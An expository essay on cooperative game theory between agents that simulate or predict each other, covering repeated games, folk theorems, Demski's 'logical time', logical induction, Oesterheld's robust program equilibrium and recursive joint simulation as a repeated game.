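# Games between agents that simulate each other, viewed as repeated games in logical time

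## Games, repetition and reasoning in stages

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers do. A game consists of players, the actions open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In textbook cases, players can only guess at each other's thinking. A smaller literature, shared between game theory and decision theory, treats players who can work out each other's choices in detail, such as programs that can read or run each other's code. Such a player may first work out how a shorter or simpler version of the encounter would end, then reason about a longer one. Each such step of reasoning, or each simulation nested inside another, is a stage. Some decision theorists hold that stages work like the earlier rounds of a repeated game, so that two agents who meet only once have in effect met many times.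 The claim matters because self-interested players can achieve much more together when a game is repeated.

### Two games

In the story that gives the Prisoner's Dilemma its name, two prisoners are held separately, and a prosecutor offers each leniency for testifying against the other. Each prisoner is better off testifying whatever the other does, yet both do worse when both testify than when both stay silent. In the abstract version, staying silent is called "cooperate" and testifying is called "defect". In each cell of the table below, the first number is the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who chooses the column.

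| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning the row player gets more by defecting whatever the column player does.

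Chicken has a different structure. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If only one swerves, the other wins, and if neither swerves, they crash.

| Chicken | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

No action dominates here. A driver does best by going straight if the other will swerve, and by swerving if the other will go straight, so each has a strong interest in what the other expects.

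### Equilibrium in a single play

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that no player could gain by changing only her own. The strategies may be random. In the Dilemma the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, since a player who cooperates always gains by switching. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In two of them one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In the third each driver swerves with probability 1/3. This leaves the other indifferent between the two actions, because swerving yields 3 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 5/3 and going straight yields 5 × 1/3 = 5/3. Both drivers do poorly here, because they crash with probability 4/9.

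Correlated equilibrium is a broader notion. A device such as a traffic light draws a combination of actions at random and shows each player only her own part. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying when the others obey. In Chicken, the device can be a fair coin. On heads, the row driver is told to go straight and the column driver to swerve, and on tails the roles are reversed. A driver told to go straight gets 5 by obeying and would get 3 by swerving. A driver told to swerve gets 1 by obeying and would get 0 by going straight. Both therefore obey, nobody crashes, and each driver's expected payoff is 3, compared with 5/3 when they randomise independently.

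Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, showed that individually rational choices must produce a correlated equilibrium under two assumptions. The first is that the players have a common prior, meaning that they start with the same initial probabilities, so their beliefs differ only because of what each has learned. The second is that it is common knowledge that each player maximises expected utility, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

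Correlation does not help players cooperate in the Dilemma, however. Suppose a device recommends cooperation to a player, who then believes with probability *q* that the other will cooperate. The recommendation may inform her belief, but her own action has no effect on what the other does. Obeying therefore yields 3*q*, while disobeying yields 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*, which is larger for every value of *q*. A rational player would never follow a recommendation to cooperate, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium, as Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) remark in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*.

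### Repeated play

Repeating the game creates that effect. In a repeated game, players play the same base game round after round, and each sees what happened in earlier rounds before choosing again. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history, so a player can reward or punish earlier actions.

Theorists usually model an open-ended relationship as a game in which each round is followed by another with a fixed continuation probability *p*. Such a game lasts 1/(1 − *p*) rounds on average. An equivalent model has infinitely many rounds, with payoffs discounted by a factor of *p* per round. Every pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both models. To keep totals on the scale of the base game, theorists multiply them by 1 − *p*, so that successive rounds have weights 1 − *p*, *p*(1 − *p*), *p*²(1 − *p*) and so on, which add up to one. A player who receives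 3 in every round then has a total of 3.

The best-known strategy for sustaining cooperation is grim trigger: cooperate until the other player has once defected, then defect for ever. If both players use it, both cooperate throughout and each gets 3. A player who defects in the first round gets 5 at once, with weight 1 − *p*. From then on the other player defects, and the best available reply is to defect too, for 1 per round with total weight *p*. Cooperation is therefore stable when

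3 ≥ 5(1 − *p*) + *p*,

which simplifies to *p* ≥ 1/2. Defecting in a later round brings no advantage over defecting in the first, because the future looks the same from every round in which nobody has yet defected. With *p* = 0.9 the defector ends up with 1.4 in place of 3, while with *p* = 0.25 she gets 4 and the arrangement collapses. The threshold depends on the payoffs. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use a version of the Dilemma in which the lone defector gets 4, and there a continuation probability of 1/3 is enough.

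Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, punishes defection more lightly and so requires more patient players. Against it, a player can defect once and then restore cooperation by cooperating in the next round for a payoff of 0. This gives 5 + 0*p* over the two rounds, while steady cooperation gives 3 + 3*p*, so with the payoffs above tit for tat deters this deviation only if *p* ≥ 2/3.

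Mutual cooperation is one of very many outcomes that repetition can sustain. How many depends on the minmax value, which is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold a player who responds as well as possible. In the Dilemma, the opponent can do the most harm by defecting, and the best reply yields 1. In Chicken, the opponent can do the most harm by going straight, and the best reply, swerving, also yields 1. The minmax value is therefore 1 for every player in both games, although in Chicken a player who enforces it by going straight risks a crash.

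The folk theorem, so called because it circulated among game theorists before anyone published it, applies to any combination of payoffs that the players could reach by mixing or alternating the outcomes of the base game, and in which every player gets more than her minmax value. For every *p* close enough to 1, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with exactly those payoffs. The proof generalises grim trigger. The players follow a schedule of actions that produces the payoffs, and if anyone departs from it, the others hold her to her minmax value from then on. Since the schedule gives her more than that, a sufficiently patient player stays with it. There are several theorems of this kind. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Swistak (2025) explains that the plural "folk theorems" is customary because the same abundance of equilibria appears in different versions of the repeated Dilemma.

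Some of these equilibria are very unfair. Suppose the row player must cooperate in every round, while the column player cooperates in two rounds out of five and defects in the rest, and any departure brings permanent mutual defection. The row player averages 1.2 and the column player 4.2. A patient row player accepts this because 1.2 still exceeds the 1 she would get after deviating. Mutual defection in every round also remains an equilibrium, whatever the value of *p*. Repetition thus makes cooperation possible, but it doesn't make cooperation likely or determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

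### A known last round

All of this requires that the players never know they are in the last round. Suppose they know that there will be exactly 100 rounds of the Dilemma. No rounds follow round 100, so neither player can be rewarded or punished later, and both defect as they would in a single play. In round 99, they know that both will defect in round 100 whatever they do now, so they have nothing to gain later by cooperating, and they defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to the first round.

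Kovarik and colleagues write that defection in every round is the only Nash equilibrium of the Dilemma repeated 100 times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) entry gives a more careful account. There are many Nash equilibria, because a strategy can include an instruction to cooperate after some event that never occurs. Only one of them is subgame-perfect, which means that the strategies remain best replies to each other from every point the game could reach. In all of these equilibria, the players defect in all 100 rounds.

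The argument works even if the players don't know the exact number of rounds. According to the Stanford entry, Gregory Kavka observed in 1983 that any upper bound is enough, provided that it is common knowledge. A shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second and will live less than a thousand years has such a bound with each customer, so by this argument neither should ever trust the other. In practice, according to the same entry, people play long games of fixed length much as they play games of indeterminate length, except in the final few rounds. This casts doubt on the assumption that everyone reasons all the way back from the last round and expects everyone else to do so. The assumption is more plausible for machines with a fixed and public allowance of computing time.

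Cooperation in the Dilemma unravels completely because the game has only one equilibrium, which the players must play in the last round. Chicken has several equilibria, which can serve as rewards and penalties even in a short game. In a three-round game, two drivers can plan to swerve in the first round and then take turns going straight, which gives each of them 6 over the last two rounds. If one driver goes straight in the first round, the other goes straight in both remaining rounds, and the offender gets only 2 from those rounds. Going straight at the start therefore gains a driver 2 but loses 4 later, so both drivers swerve even though they know when the game will end. Results about repetition in the Dilemma do not automatically hold for other base games.

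### Agents that run each other

Two computer programs can play the Dilemma once, each with access to the other's code. This is a program game, in which each player submits a program that can read, run or reason about the other programs, and the programs choose the actions. The ordinary idea of a simultaneous choice fits such games poorly. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* notes that two choices count as simultaneous when each player decides without knowing the other's action, but programs that inspect each other may well have this information.

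The natural plan for each program is to find out what the other will do and then respond. Program A begins by running program B, but B begins by running A, so the simulated B starts a simulation of A, which runs B again. Each call waits for the result of the next, and because there is no last call, neither program terminates, as Conitzer and Oesterheld point out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program can avoid this by ignoring its opponent and playing the dominant action, but that leads back to mutual defection.

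More computing power would not help, and part of the problem isn't computational. If one program's rule is to copy the other's action and the other's rule is to do the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both rules. If both rules are to copy, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy them, and the rules don't determine which one the programs play. Some procedures escape the regress, for instance by giving every level of simulation a small chance of acting without simulating further.

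### Logical uncertainty and updateless choice

An agent that cannot run its opponent to the end has to estimate what the opponent will do. Its uncertainty is logical, meaning that it does not yet know what a computation returns. Ordinary uncertainty concerns facts that an observation would settle, such as which card lies face down. The output of a program on a given input follows from the code by calculation alone, so someone who has the code can still be uncertain of the output until they finish the calculation. Most people are similarly uncertain whether the billionth decimal digit of the square root of 3 is even. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it gives every logical truth probability 1 and so treats the reasoner as having already completed every calculation. Real reasoners rely on shorter calculations and on similar cases. Abram Demski's *In Logical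 Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) notes that a prediction based on anything other than running the computation itself has some chance of being wrong.

Most theories of rational choice say that an agent should take in everything it has learned and then pick the best remaining action. An updateless agent instead chooses a policy, a rule for what to do given each thing it might observe or compute. It picks the policy that looks best by its initial beliefs and keeps to it whatever it later learns or computes. The standard example is Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which a driver finds a stranded traveller in the desert and can read from his face whether he will pay for the ride once they reach town. If the traveller would decide afresh in town, he would already be safe and would keep his money, so the driver leaves him behind. He gets the ride if he holds to a policy of paying. In Chicken,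 the corresponding policy is to go straight regardless of what one discovers about the other driver, which yields 5 against an opponent who foresees it and swerves. *An extension of Aumann's approach for reducing game theory* describes a model in which updateless agents exploit more conventional ones in Chicken, if the players can see enough of each other's dispositions. When two updateless agents meet, the same model permits a wide variety of outcomes, and two drivers who both hold to "straight" get nothing.

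### The question

Grim trigger works because a defection in one round is visible in the next, and because another round may always come. Two agents who reason about each other before a single play have something like a history of earlier rounds, since each may have examined many shorter or simulated versions of the game before acting. But nobody receives a payoff at those stages, and what an agent does in them may not be an action, only someone's guess about one. Demski nevertheless proposed that agents can use the strategies of repeated play in a game they play only once. Does their reasoning count as earlier play?

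## The claim that every game is repeated in logical time

Demski claims that every game is repeated in logical time, an ordering in which one computation is later than another if it depends on the other or takes it into account. The term came out of a conference call, and Demski doesn't remember who first used it. He introduced it as an informal aid to intuition, asked readers not to take it too seriously and had no interest in defining it formally. The name sounds like a contradiction because logical truths are timeless, and one commenter suggested "functional time" instead. Demski preferred the original because it brings out the paradox that any system of proof has to derive some of these timeless truths before others.

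### Earlier and later without a clock

A chess player considers moving her bishop, plays the game forward in her head, finds that she loses after several moves, and leaves the bishop where it is. The losing game has a definite course even though nobody plays it on a board, and her real move depends on that course. In Demski's terms, her real game is logically later than the one she imagined.

He also applies the idea to Parfit's Hitchhiker, with Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studied facial expressions, as the driver. Ekman may never have seen this traveller keep or break a promise, but he has watched many other people do so. That experience helps him only because the traveller decides by a process much like theirs. Demski places the general connection between expressions and behaviour far back in logical time, before both Ekman's judgement and the traveller's choice. In clock time, Ekman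 judges before the traveller pays or refuses, but anyone who predicts an event is trying to take it into account, and so to get into its logical future.

A more exact picture uses a machine that proves every theorem of some formal system, shortest proofs first. The logical time of a theorem is the moment when the machine reaches it. If "agent A cooperates" has a proof of a thousand lines and "agent B cooperates" has one of a million, A's action comes first. Demski stresses that this is only a way of picturing which logical facts depend on which. Given a full theory of that dependence, logical time would add nothing formally.

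Two agents who try to predict each other are each trying to be later in logical time. They can't both succeed if the ordering is strict, yet in a Nash equilibrium each player responds to the other's actual strategy, as if each came after the other. Demski leaves open whether logical time can contain such loops or whether they are a flaw in the traditional models. Being later is also not always wise, since a driver in Chicken may prefer to be earlier.

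### How a single game acquires earlier rounds

A limited agent cannot work out the whole problem in front of it, so it makes forecasts by examining similar problems that are small enough to handle. This makes its decision logically later than those cases. Demski observes that the similar problems include the same game, played by the same two agents when both have had less time to think. What they would do with less time is as definite as the course of the imagined chess game, and agents with more time can find it out and respond to it. Since strategies for repeated games only respond to earlier play, Demski concludes that agents who are aware of logical time can play tit for tat, and therefore cooperate, in a Prisoner's Dilemma that happens only once.

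Demski restated the argument in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory. Most of game theorists' accounts of how players arrive at an equilibrium involve repetition. The players repeat the game either in reality or in imagination, as in a procedure called fictitious play, and are supposed to have learned a strategy for a single play. Demski finds this absurd. He asks what stops agents from taking advantage of the repetition if they must go through many rounds to learn what to expect of each other.

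For example, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, let A(*n*) be the action that agent A would choose after *n* units of thinking time, and B(*n*) the action that agent B would choose. With one unit, A has no smaller case to examine and cooperates, as tit for tat does in the first round. With more units, A works out B(*n* − 1) and copies it. If B follows the same rule, A(4) depends on B(3), which depends on A(2), which depends on B(1). The chain ends there, so the agents avoid the infinite regress that occurs when two programs run each other in full.

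The table shows what A does under this rule against three kinds of opponent. In each cell, the first letter is A's action and the second is B's, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| B's rule | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Time 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| Always defect | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| Defect only at time 3 | C, C | C, C | C, D | D, C | C, C |

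Only one column describes a game that takes place. If both agents have five units of time, they receive the payoffs in the last column, and the other columns are facts they can work out before they reach it. Two agents that play tit for tat get 3 each however long they think. Against an agent that always defects, A loses out only if it has a single unit of time.

The last row shows that if thinking stops at time 3, B gets 5 and A gets 0, because A would not retaliate until time 4. An opponent who knows when thinking will stop can defect at that point without penalty, as in the last round of a game of known length. This problem is worse than in an ordinary repeated game, where a player at least collects the payoffs of the earlier rounds. Here only the agents' final actions determine their payoffs.

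An uncertain stopping point would remove the difficulty. Suppose that after each unit of thinking the agents get another unit with probability *p*, and otherwise must act on their current answers. The probability that they act at a given stage then equals the weight of the corresponding round in a discounted repeated game. B's expected payoff from any policy is therefore the same as in the repeated game, and tit for tat again deters defection if *p* is at least 2/3. But Demski specifies no stopping rule, and without one the analogy alone doesn't give B a reason to cooperate at the stage when the agents act.

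### Copying a move before it happens

Prediction could supply that reason. If B's policy is to cooperate until time 3 and then defect, A may be able to recognise this from B's code or from the behaviour of similar agents, and can then defect at time 3 as well. In *Pavlov Generalizes* (2019), Demski writes that tit for tat works this way in a logical setting, where it tries to copy the other player's move in the present round instead of the previous one.

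His example is NicerBot, an agent that estimates the probability that the other agent will cooperate and then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. Suppose two NicerBots meet, each adds 0.05 to its estimate, and each bases that estimate on what the other would do with one unit less of thinking time. If both start at 0.4, they reach 0.45 at the next stage and certain cooperation after twelve stages. Without the addition, they would stay at whatever probability they started with. Against an agent that never cooperates, NicerBot cooperates only 5% of the time.

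NicerBot would also cooperate with a rock engraved with "I cooperate". A player gains nothing by cooperating with a rock, so the strategy needs some way to tell agents from objects. In games more complex than the Dilemma, a player also has to know which actions count as cooperation, what the other agents want and which norms they could all be expected to follow. Demski admits in the same essay that he developed his ideas about logical time on the assumption that behaviour like tit for tat was in some sense correct, and without knowing of a rival strategy called Pavlov.

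Pavlov repeats its own last move if the last round went well and changes it otherwise, so a player can use it without understanding anyone else's motives. In the logical version, an agent makes the move it predicts it will make if it expects a good result, and tries to make a different move if it expects a bad one. Demski calls this side of the subject very sketchy and thinks tit-for-tat reasoning may work better in the long run. The claim that a single game has earlier rounds is separate from any claim about how agents should respond to them.

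### Longer proofs and stronger logics

In the table, both agents have the same amount of time, but real agents may differ in how long they can think and in what they assume. Demski illustrates the second difference with the proof-ordering model. Some statements have very long proofs from one set of axioms and short proofs from a stronger set. A predictor that uses the stronger axioms can therefore establish early what an agent with weaker axioms will do, even if the agent can search through proofs of any length. The agent is later in the length of its computations and the predictor is later in the strength of its logic, so neither is later overall.

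This can lead the agent into a bad decision. Suppose the predictor plays the Dilemma against the agent and copies whatever move it proves the agent will make. The agent concludes that the predictor's move follows from a short computation and was settled long before its own choice, so it treats that move as fixed and defects. The predictor proves that the agent will defect and defects too, so each gets 1. An agent that acted as if it controlled the predictor would cooperate and get 3. An outside observer can see that the predictor's move depends on the agent's choice, but the agent, with its weaker logic, cannot.

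Demski proposes to merge the two dimensions using logical induction. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as a slow deductive process proves theorems. Each probability is the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. An algorithm is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time (the usual standard of efficient computation) can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. If a program always produces outputs in a certain range, the inductor learns this, often long before it could run the program on the inputs in question. If no efficient method predicts the distant digits of π, the inductor learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%.

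A trader in this market could bet on whatever a stronger logic proves. If the bets kept paying off, the prices would come to reflect them. In this sense, a logical inductor eventually learns to predict what stronger logics would predict. More computing time then has roughly the same effect as stronger axioms, and Demski concludes that the two are more or less a single dimension.

Logical inductors can also predict agents that think for much longer than they do. Once an agent settles into a reliable pattern of decisions, an inductor with far less computing time can learn the pattern from similar agents in similar situations. Two agents may therefore predict each other well even though neither can run the other to the end. Agent A, in the last row of the table, might in this way anticipate a defection that it has no time to compute.

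The early predictor loses some accuracy because it does not run the later agent. Its forecast cannot be infallible, since an agent with enough time could compute the forecast and do the opposite. The stronger logic carries a similar risk, which is easier to overlook. New axioms can make a consistent system inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves both that the agent will cooperate and that it will defect. Demski thinks this fallibility breaks the loop between agent and predictor, because the later agent always adds a little information, however reliable the forecast.

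Cooperation can be the better policy for A even if B makes a fair number of wrong predictions. Suppose B predicts A's move correctly with probability *q*, whichever move it is, and copies the prediction. A policy of cooperating then gives A an expected payoff of 3*q*, because A gets 0 when B wrongly predicts defection. A policy of defecting gives *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating is better if *q* is greater than 5/7, or about 71%.

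An agent at an early stage may not reach even that level. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the properties they prove hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take to appear, that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, and that it doesn't make decisions. Demski notes in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that logical induction gives essentially no guarantees about beliefs after short periods of thought. The early rounds in his argument are the decisions of agents that have thought only briefly, and those decisions may be too erratic to teach a later agent much about the final one.

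*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* proves that logical inductors of similar strength, playing the same game day after day, approach correlated equilibria of the single game, provided that in the limit a player's own move tells it nothing about the others' moves. A much stronger opponent can violate this condition by working out in advance which action the weaker player will prefer. Where the theorem applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma, it leads to mutual defection, the game's only correlated equilibrium. Demski objects that such agents learn from many copies of the game within logic but consider only the payoff of the current decision, and so do worse even in that decision. He thinks asymptotic decision theory handles the problem better, but as of 2018 it had produced no good results about games.

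### A blurred record of the past

Tit for tat depends on what happened in the previous round, and grim trigger depends on whether a defection has ever occurred. An agent that reasons under logical uncertainty usually has neither piece of information. In the 2019 essay, Demski describes the agent's expectations as a statistical summary of how similar situations turned out in the logical past. The agent's policy can respond only to that summary.

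A summary of an opponent's past play can leave out a lot, including the order of its moves. Suppose one opponent defects in the first ten of a hundred stages and cooperates in the rest, while another cooperates for ninety stages and defects in the last ten. Both have cooperated 90% of the time. After the hundredth stage, tit for tat would cooperate with the first and defect against the second, while an agent that knew only the overall frequency would have to treat them alike. A logical inductor can do better than a bare frequency if the defections follow a pattern that it can compute efficiently, but it still has no list of rounds to consult.

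Demski found this feature frustrating and said he wasn't confident the analogy was good. He thought one point in its favour was that it also fits agents that reason by proof. FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, corresponds to the grim trigger strategy. He described the whole discussion as intuition and "far from a proof of anything".

### Learning with and without memory

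In a comment on the 2018 post, migueltorrescosta asked why agents could not use repetition to learn a single game without turning it into a repeated game. He distinguished two ways of playing the same game many times. With memory, players can consult earlier rounds before each move and use strategies such as tit for tat. Without memory, they can still adjust their estimates of how likely each move is, but their strategies cannot refer to particular rounds. He suggested that repeating the game without memory could let players learn how best to play it once.

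Demski replied that an agent with no memory could not learn. Even if strategies are not allowed to depend on history, the method of learning still does, and a cleverer method will exploit this. In Chicken, a learner could go straight for a while, check whether the other player was learning to swerve, and go straight for good if so. Such a learner already influences its opponent's later behaviour, as players of repeated games do, so Demski saw no principled line between play without memory and repeated play. He also asked what real situation the version without memory was meant to describe.

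In the Dilemma, a player who only estimates how often the other cooperates, and then picks the best reply for the current round, will always defect, because defection is dominant. Cooperation becomes possible only if players respond to earlier rounds and expect others to respond to their own moves. Demski is right that an agent with a history has no reason to throw it away. But an opponent who might influence that history gains from doing so only if it affects the stage where payoffs count, which brings back the problem of the last column.

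If a single game is already a repeated game, agents might try to learn that repeated game by playing the whole of it many times. Demski rejects this idea because a player who remembers every session while making its opponent forget is still in one long game, and if both forget, neither learns. Another commenter, JenniferRM, described something close to what Demski had ruled out. A player could imagine many matches between agents that start from different hunches, adopt the hunch that does best, and stick to it in the real game, much as someone might adopt tit for tat because it tends to win tournaments.

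A third commenter, dranorter, thought the idea of limited memory was partly right. An agent can calculate exactly what its opponent will do but refuse to look at parts of the result, and so stay in the logical past. Memory might also be imperfect in different ways at every step. The result would be a mess instead of well-defined games and sessions, but dranorter remarked that the mess looks more like logical time.

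### Whose logical clock?

The same commenter gave what he called the original motivating example for the term. A traveller in the desert has just told Ekman that he will pay, and Ekman has seen that he is lying. The traveller wants a second chance. Repeating the promise won't help, even if he now hides the lie better, because he is still the person who had to lie a moment ago. He has to show that something has changed, and if anything has, it is that some logical time has passed.

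In dranorter's telling, the encounter has a logical past. An earlier version of the traveller got his ride from an earlier Ekman and didn't pay. Ekman learned from this, and a later version of the traveller, who wasn't expecting it, died in the desert. The present traveller must convince Ekman that he comes after both events and has learned from them. He must also convince Ekman that he won't change his mind in the car, where he will have time to think and could move further into the logical future. He needs to show that he has already considered everything that could affect whether he pays, although in clock time he won't decide until they reach town.

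If Ekman and the traveller had the same notion of logical time, and knew it, this might be easy. The traveller could mention a trivial detail of the imagined past, or give an agreed signal, as people do to prove they remember a real event. But agents may be unable to use the same imaginary history, or may have no incentive to. For example, one agent might treat games with less thinking time as its past, while the other uses games with smaller payoffs. According to dranorter, one of the real questions the terminology raises is when, and to what extent, agents have reason to adopt compatible clocks.

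In Chicken, a mismatch can lower both agents' payoffs. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* describes two inductors that start with opposite biases, one towards going straight on even-numbered days and the other on odd-numbered days. Each plausibly learns to swerve when the other goes straight, so they take turns and average 3 each with the payoffs used here. Taking turns works because both count the same days. If their counts differed by one and neither adjusted, they would crash on half of the days and both swerve on the others, averaging 1.5 each. Agents in a repeated game can notice the crashes and correct the count, but two agents who each imagine the repetition privately see only the rounds they have imagined.

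The 2019 essay gives a reason to expect such mismatches between updateless agents. Each agent chooses its policy from behind a veil of ignorance, using only its initial beliefs, and Demski points out that ignorant agents have no reason to construct the same veil. People's assumptions often match, he argues, because they have dealt with essentially the same reality for a long time and learned a lot about it. He therefore suggests that agents should learn from the results of their own reasoning, even if they remain updateless about what they observe, although he is uncomfortable treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently. Such learning may lead two agents to the same clock, but the argument doesn't guarantee this. A guarantee would require a procedure that fixes the stages for both agents in advance.

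## Simulation procedures that are provably equivalent to repeated games

When a simulation procedure has the same stages for every player and no player knows which stage will count, its stages provably correspond to the rounds of a repeated game. The simplest such procedure is a program game in which each player's program runs the other's program before it acts.

### A program that copies its opponent

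The earliest cooperative programs compared the opponent's code with their own instead of running it, cooperating if the two were identical and defecting otherwise. If both players submit the same program of this kind, each gets 3, and a player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1. But cooperation depends on the text matching exactly. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies games between programs at Carnegie Mellon University, told Filan (2026), in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that an extra space would prevent it. Rewording the rule in one program as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" would also prevent it.

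*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that responds to its opponent's behaviour instead of its opponent's source code. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the opponent's resulting action. It resembles NicerBot, which estimates how often its opponent will cooperate and cooperates slightly more often than that, but it runs the opponent instead of making an estimate.

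When two copies meet, each starts a chain of simulations. Every program in the chain has a chance ε of cooperating without starting another simulation, so the chain contains exactly *k* simulations with probability (1 − ε)^*k* ε. It therefore ends with probability 1, after (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, or 99 if ε is 0.01. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the action of the one it simulated, so both real programs always cooperate and each player gets 3.

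A program that always defects gets 5 when its opponent cooperates without simulating, and 1 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5ε + (1 − ε), so it gains nothing over cooperation when

5ε + (1 − ε) ≤ 3,

which means ε ≤ 1/2. With ε = 0.01 it gets 1.04.

A program that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. If it defects with a small probability *d*, it gains about 2*d*, because defecting against a cooperator yields 5 instead of 3. With probability (1 − ε)*d*, its opponent simulates a defection and copies it, which lowers the program's payoff by 3. Occasional defection is therefore unprofitable only if 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), or ε ≤ 1/3. With ε = 0.4, a constant defector gets only 2.6, but a program that defects one time in six gets about 3.02. When ε is at most 1/3, no program gets more than 3 against Oesterheld's, so two copies of it form a Nash equilibrium. If we treat 1 − ε as the continuation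 probability *p*, the condition becomes *p* ≥ 2/3, which is the same condition under which tit for tat deters a single defection in the repeated Dilemma.

The equilibrium also holds when the programs differ in some ways. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld shows that his program forms a cooperative equilibrium with one that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Robustness has no formal definition in this work. Oesterheld told Filan that researchers prove the programs form a Nash equilibrium and then argue informally that harmless changes would not break the equilibrium.

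Oesterheld extended the method to other two-player games and other strategies. The resulting program plays the strategy's opening move with probability ε, and otherwise plays the strategy's response to the opponent's simulated action. He proved that such programs inherit properties of the strategies they are based on. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that each program has access only to the previous round, so it can play tit for tat but not grim trigger, which requires a record of every earlier round.

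In a program game, the rational players are the people who submit the programs, and a program in the middle of a chain only follows its instructions. So the result doesn't show that an agent making its own decision at each stage would treat the stages as rounds. In recursive joint simulation, however, the simulated agents are themselves the players.

### Watching a simulation together

Kovarik and colleagues give two agents a device that simulates their encounter and shows the result to both of them. The agents then act, and only their real actions earn payoffs.

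A single simulation does not help agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the simulated copies cannot run simulations themselves, agents who have just watched a simulation know that they are real. Nobody will respond to their next move, so they defect regardless of what they saw. The interaction is equivalent to a two-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which only the second round's payoffs count, and mutual defection is still the only equilibrium outcome.

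The device therefore has to give the copies a device too. To prevent an endless regress, it refuses each request for a simulation with probability 1 − *p*. The procedure has four steps:

1. With probability 1 − *p*, the device refuses to simulate, and the history of play is empty.
2. With probability *p*, the device runs this whole procedure on copies of the agents, starting from step 1, and takes the history that results.
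3. Both agents see the history, and each chooses an action.
4. The device adds the two actions to the end of the history.

The last pair of actions in the outermost history determines the payoffs. In the table's example, the device simulates twice and then refuses.

| Who acts | What they have seen | Corresponding round | Do the payoffs count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies in the inner simulation | Nothing | 0 | No |
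| Copies in the outer simulation | Round 0 | 1 | No |
| The real agents | Rounds 0 and 1 | 2 | Yes |

The innermost simulation starts last but finishes first, so it corresponds to the first round of a repeated game, and the real encounter corresponds to the final round. An agent in any round knows how many rounds came before it but not whether any will follow.

### Why the two games are equivalent

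The proof uses an intermediate game, a repeated game with continuation probability *p* in which the players receive only the payoff of the last round.

In an ordinary repeated game with rounds counted from zero, the payoff of round *k* has weight *p*^*k*(1 − *p*). In the intermediate game, the players receive the full payoff of round *k* only if the game ends there. They reach that round with probability *p*^*k* and then stop with probability 1 − *p*, so the weight is again *p*^*k*(1 − *p*). The players don't know whether another round will follow, so their actions can't depend on it. Every combination of strategies therefore has the same expected payoffs in both games.

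In recursive joint simulation, the device randomly determines the number of rounds before anyone acts, while in the intermediate game chance determines it round by round. This is the only difference between the two games, and it does not affect players who cannot observe it. In both games, the probability of a particular history that ends in round *k* is *p*^*k*(1 − *p*) multiplied by the probability that the players' strategies produce those actions, and the same last pair of actions gives the same payoffs.

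The equivalence with the ordinary repeated game holds only for average payoffs. Suppose that *p* is 0.99 and both players always cooperate. In the ordinary game, each earns 0.03 per round after scaling, so each player's total is 0.03 if the game lasts one round and 6 if it lasts two hundred, with an average of 3. In recursive joint simulation, each gets exactly 3 however many simulations the device runs.

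Since the expected payoffs are always the same, the Nash equilibria are also the same. The folk theorem therefore carries over for any number of players, and the very unfair equilibria do too.

Kovarik and colleagues also allow the chance of a further simulation to vary with depth. They imagine a person who must pull a lever to start each simulation and will at some point lose patience. If the successive chances are *p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂, …, round *k* has weight *p*₀*p*₁…*p*ₖ₋₁(1 − *p*ₖ). The equivalence holds as long as the recursion is certain to stop eventually, though a known limit on the number of simulations makes the game finitely repeated.

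### The Dilemma with a 1% refusal rate

Suppose the device refuses 1% of requests (*p* = 0.99) and both agents play grim trigger, treating the history they see as the earlier rounds. Then every copy cooperates, and so do the real agents, who each get a payoff of 3.

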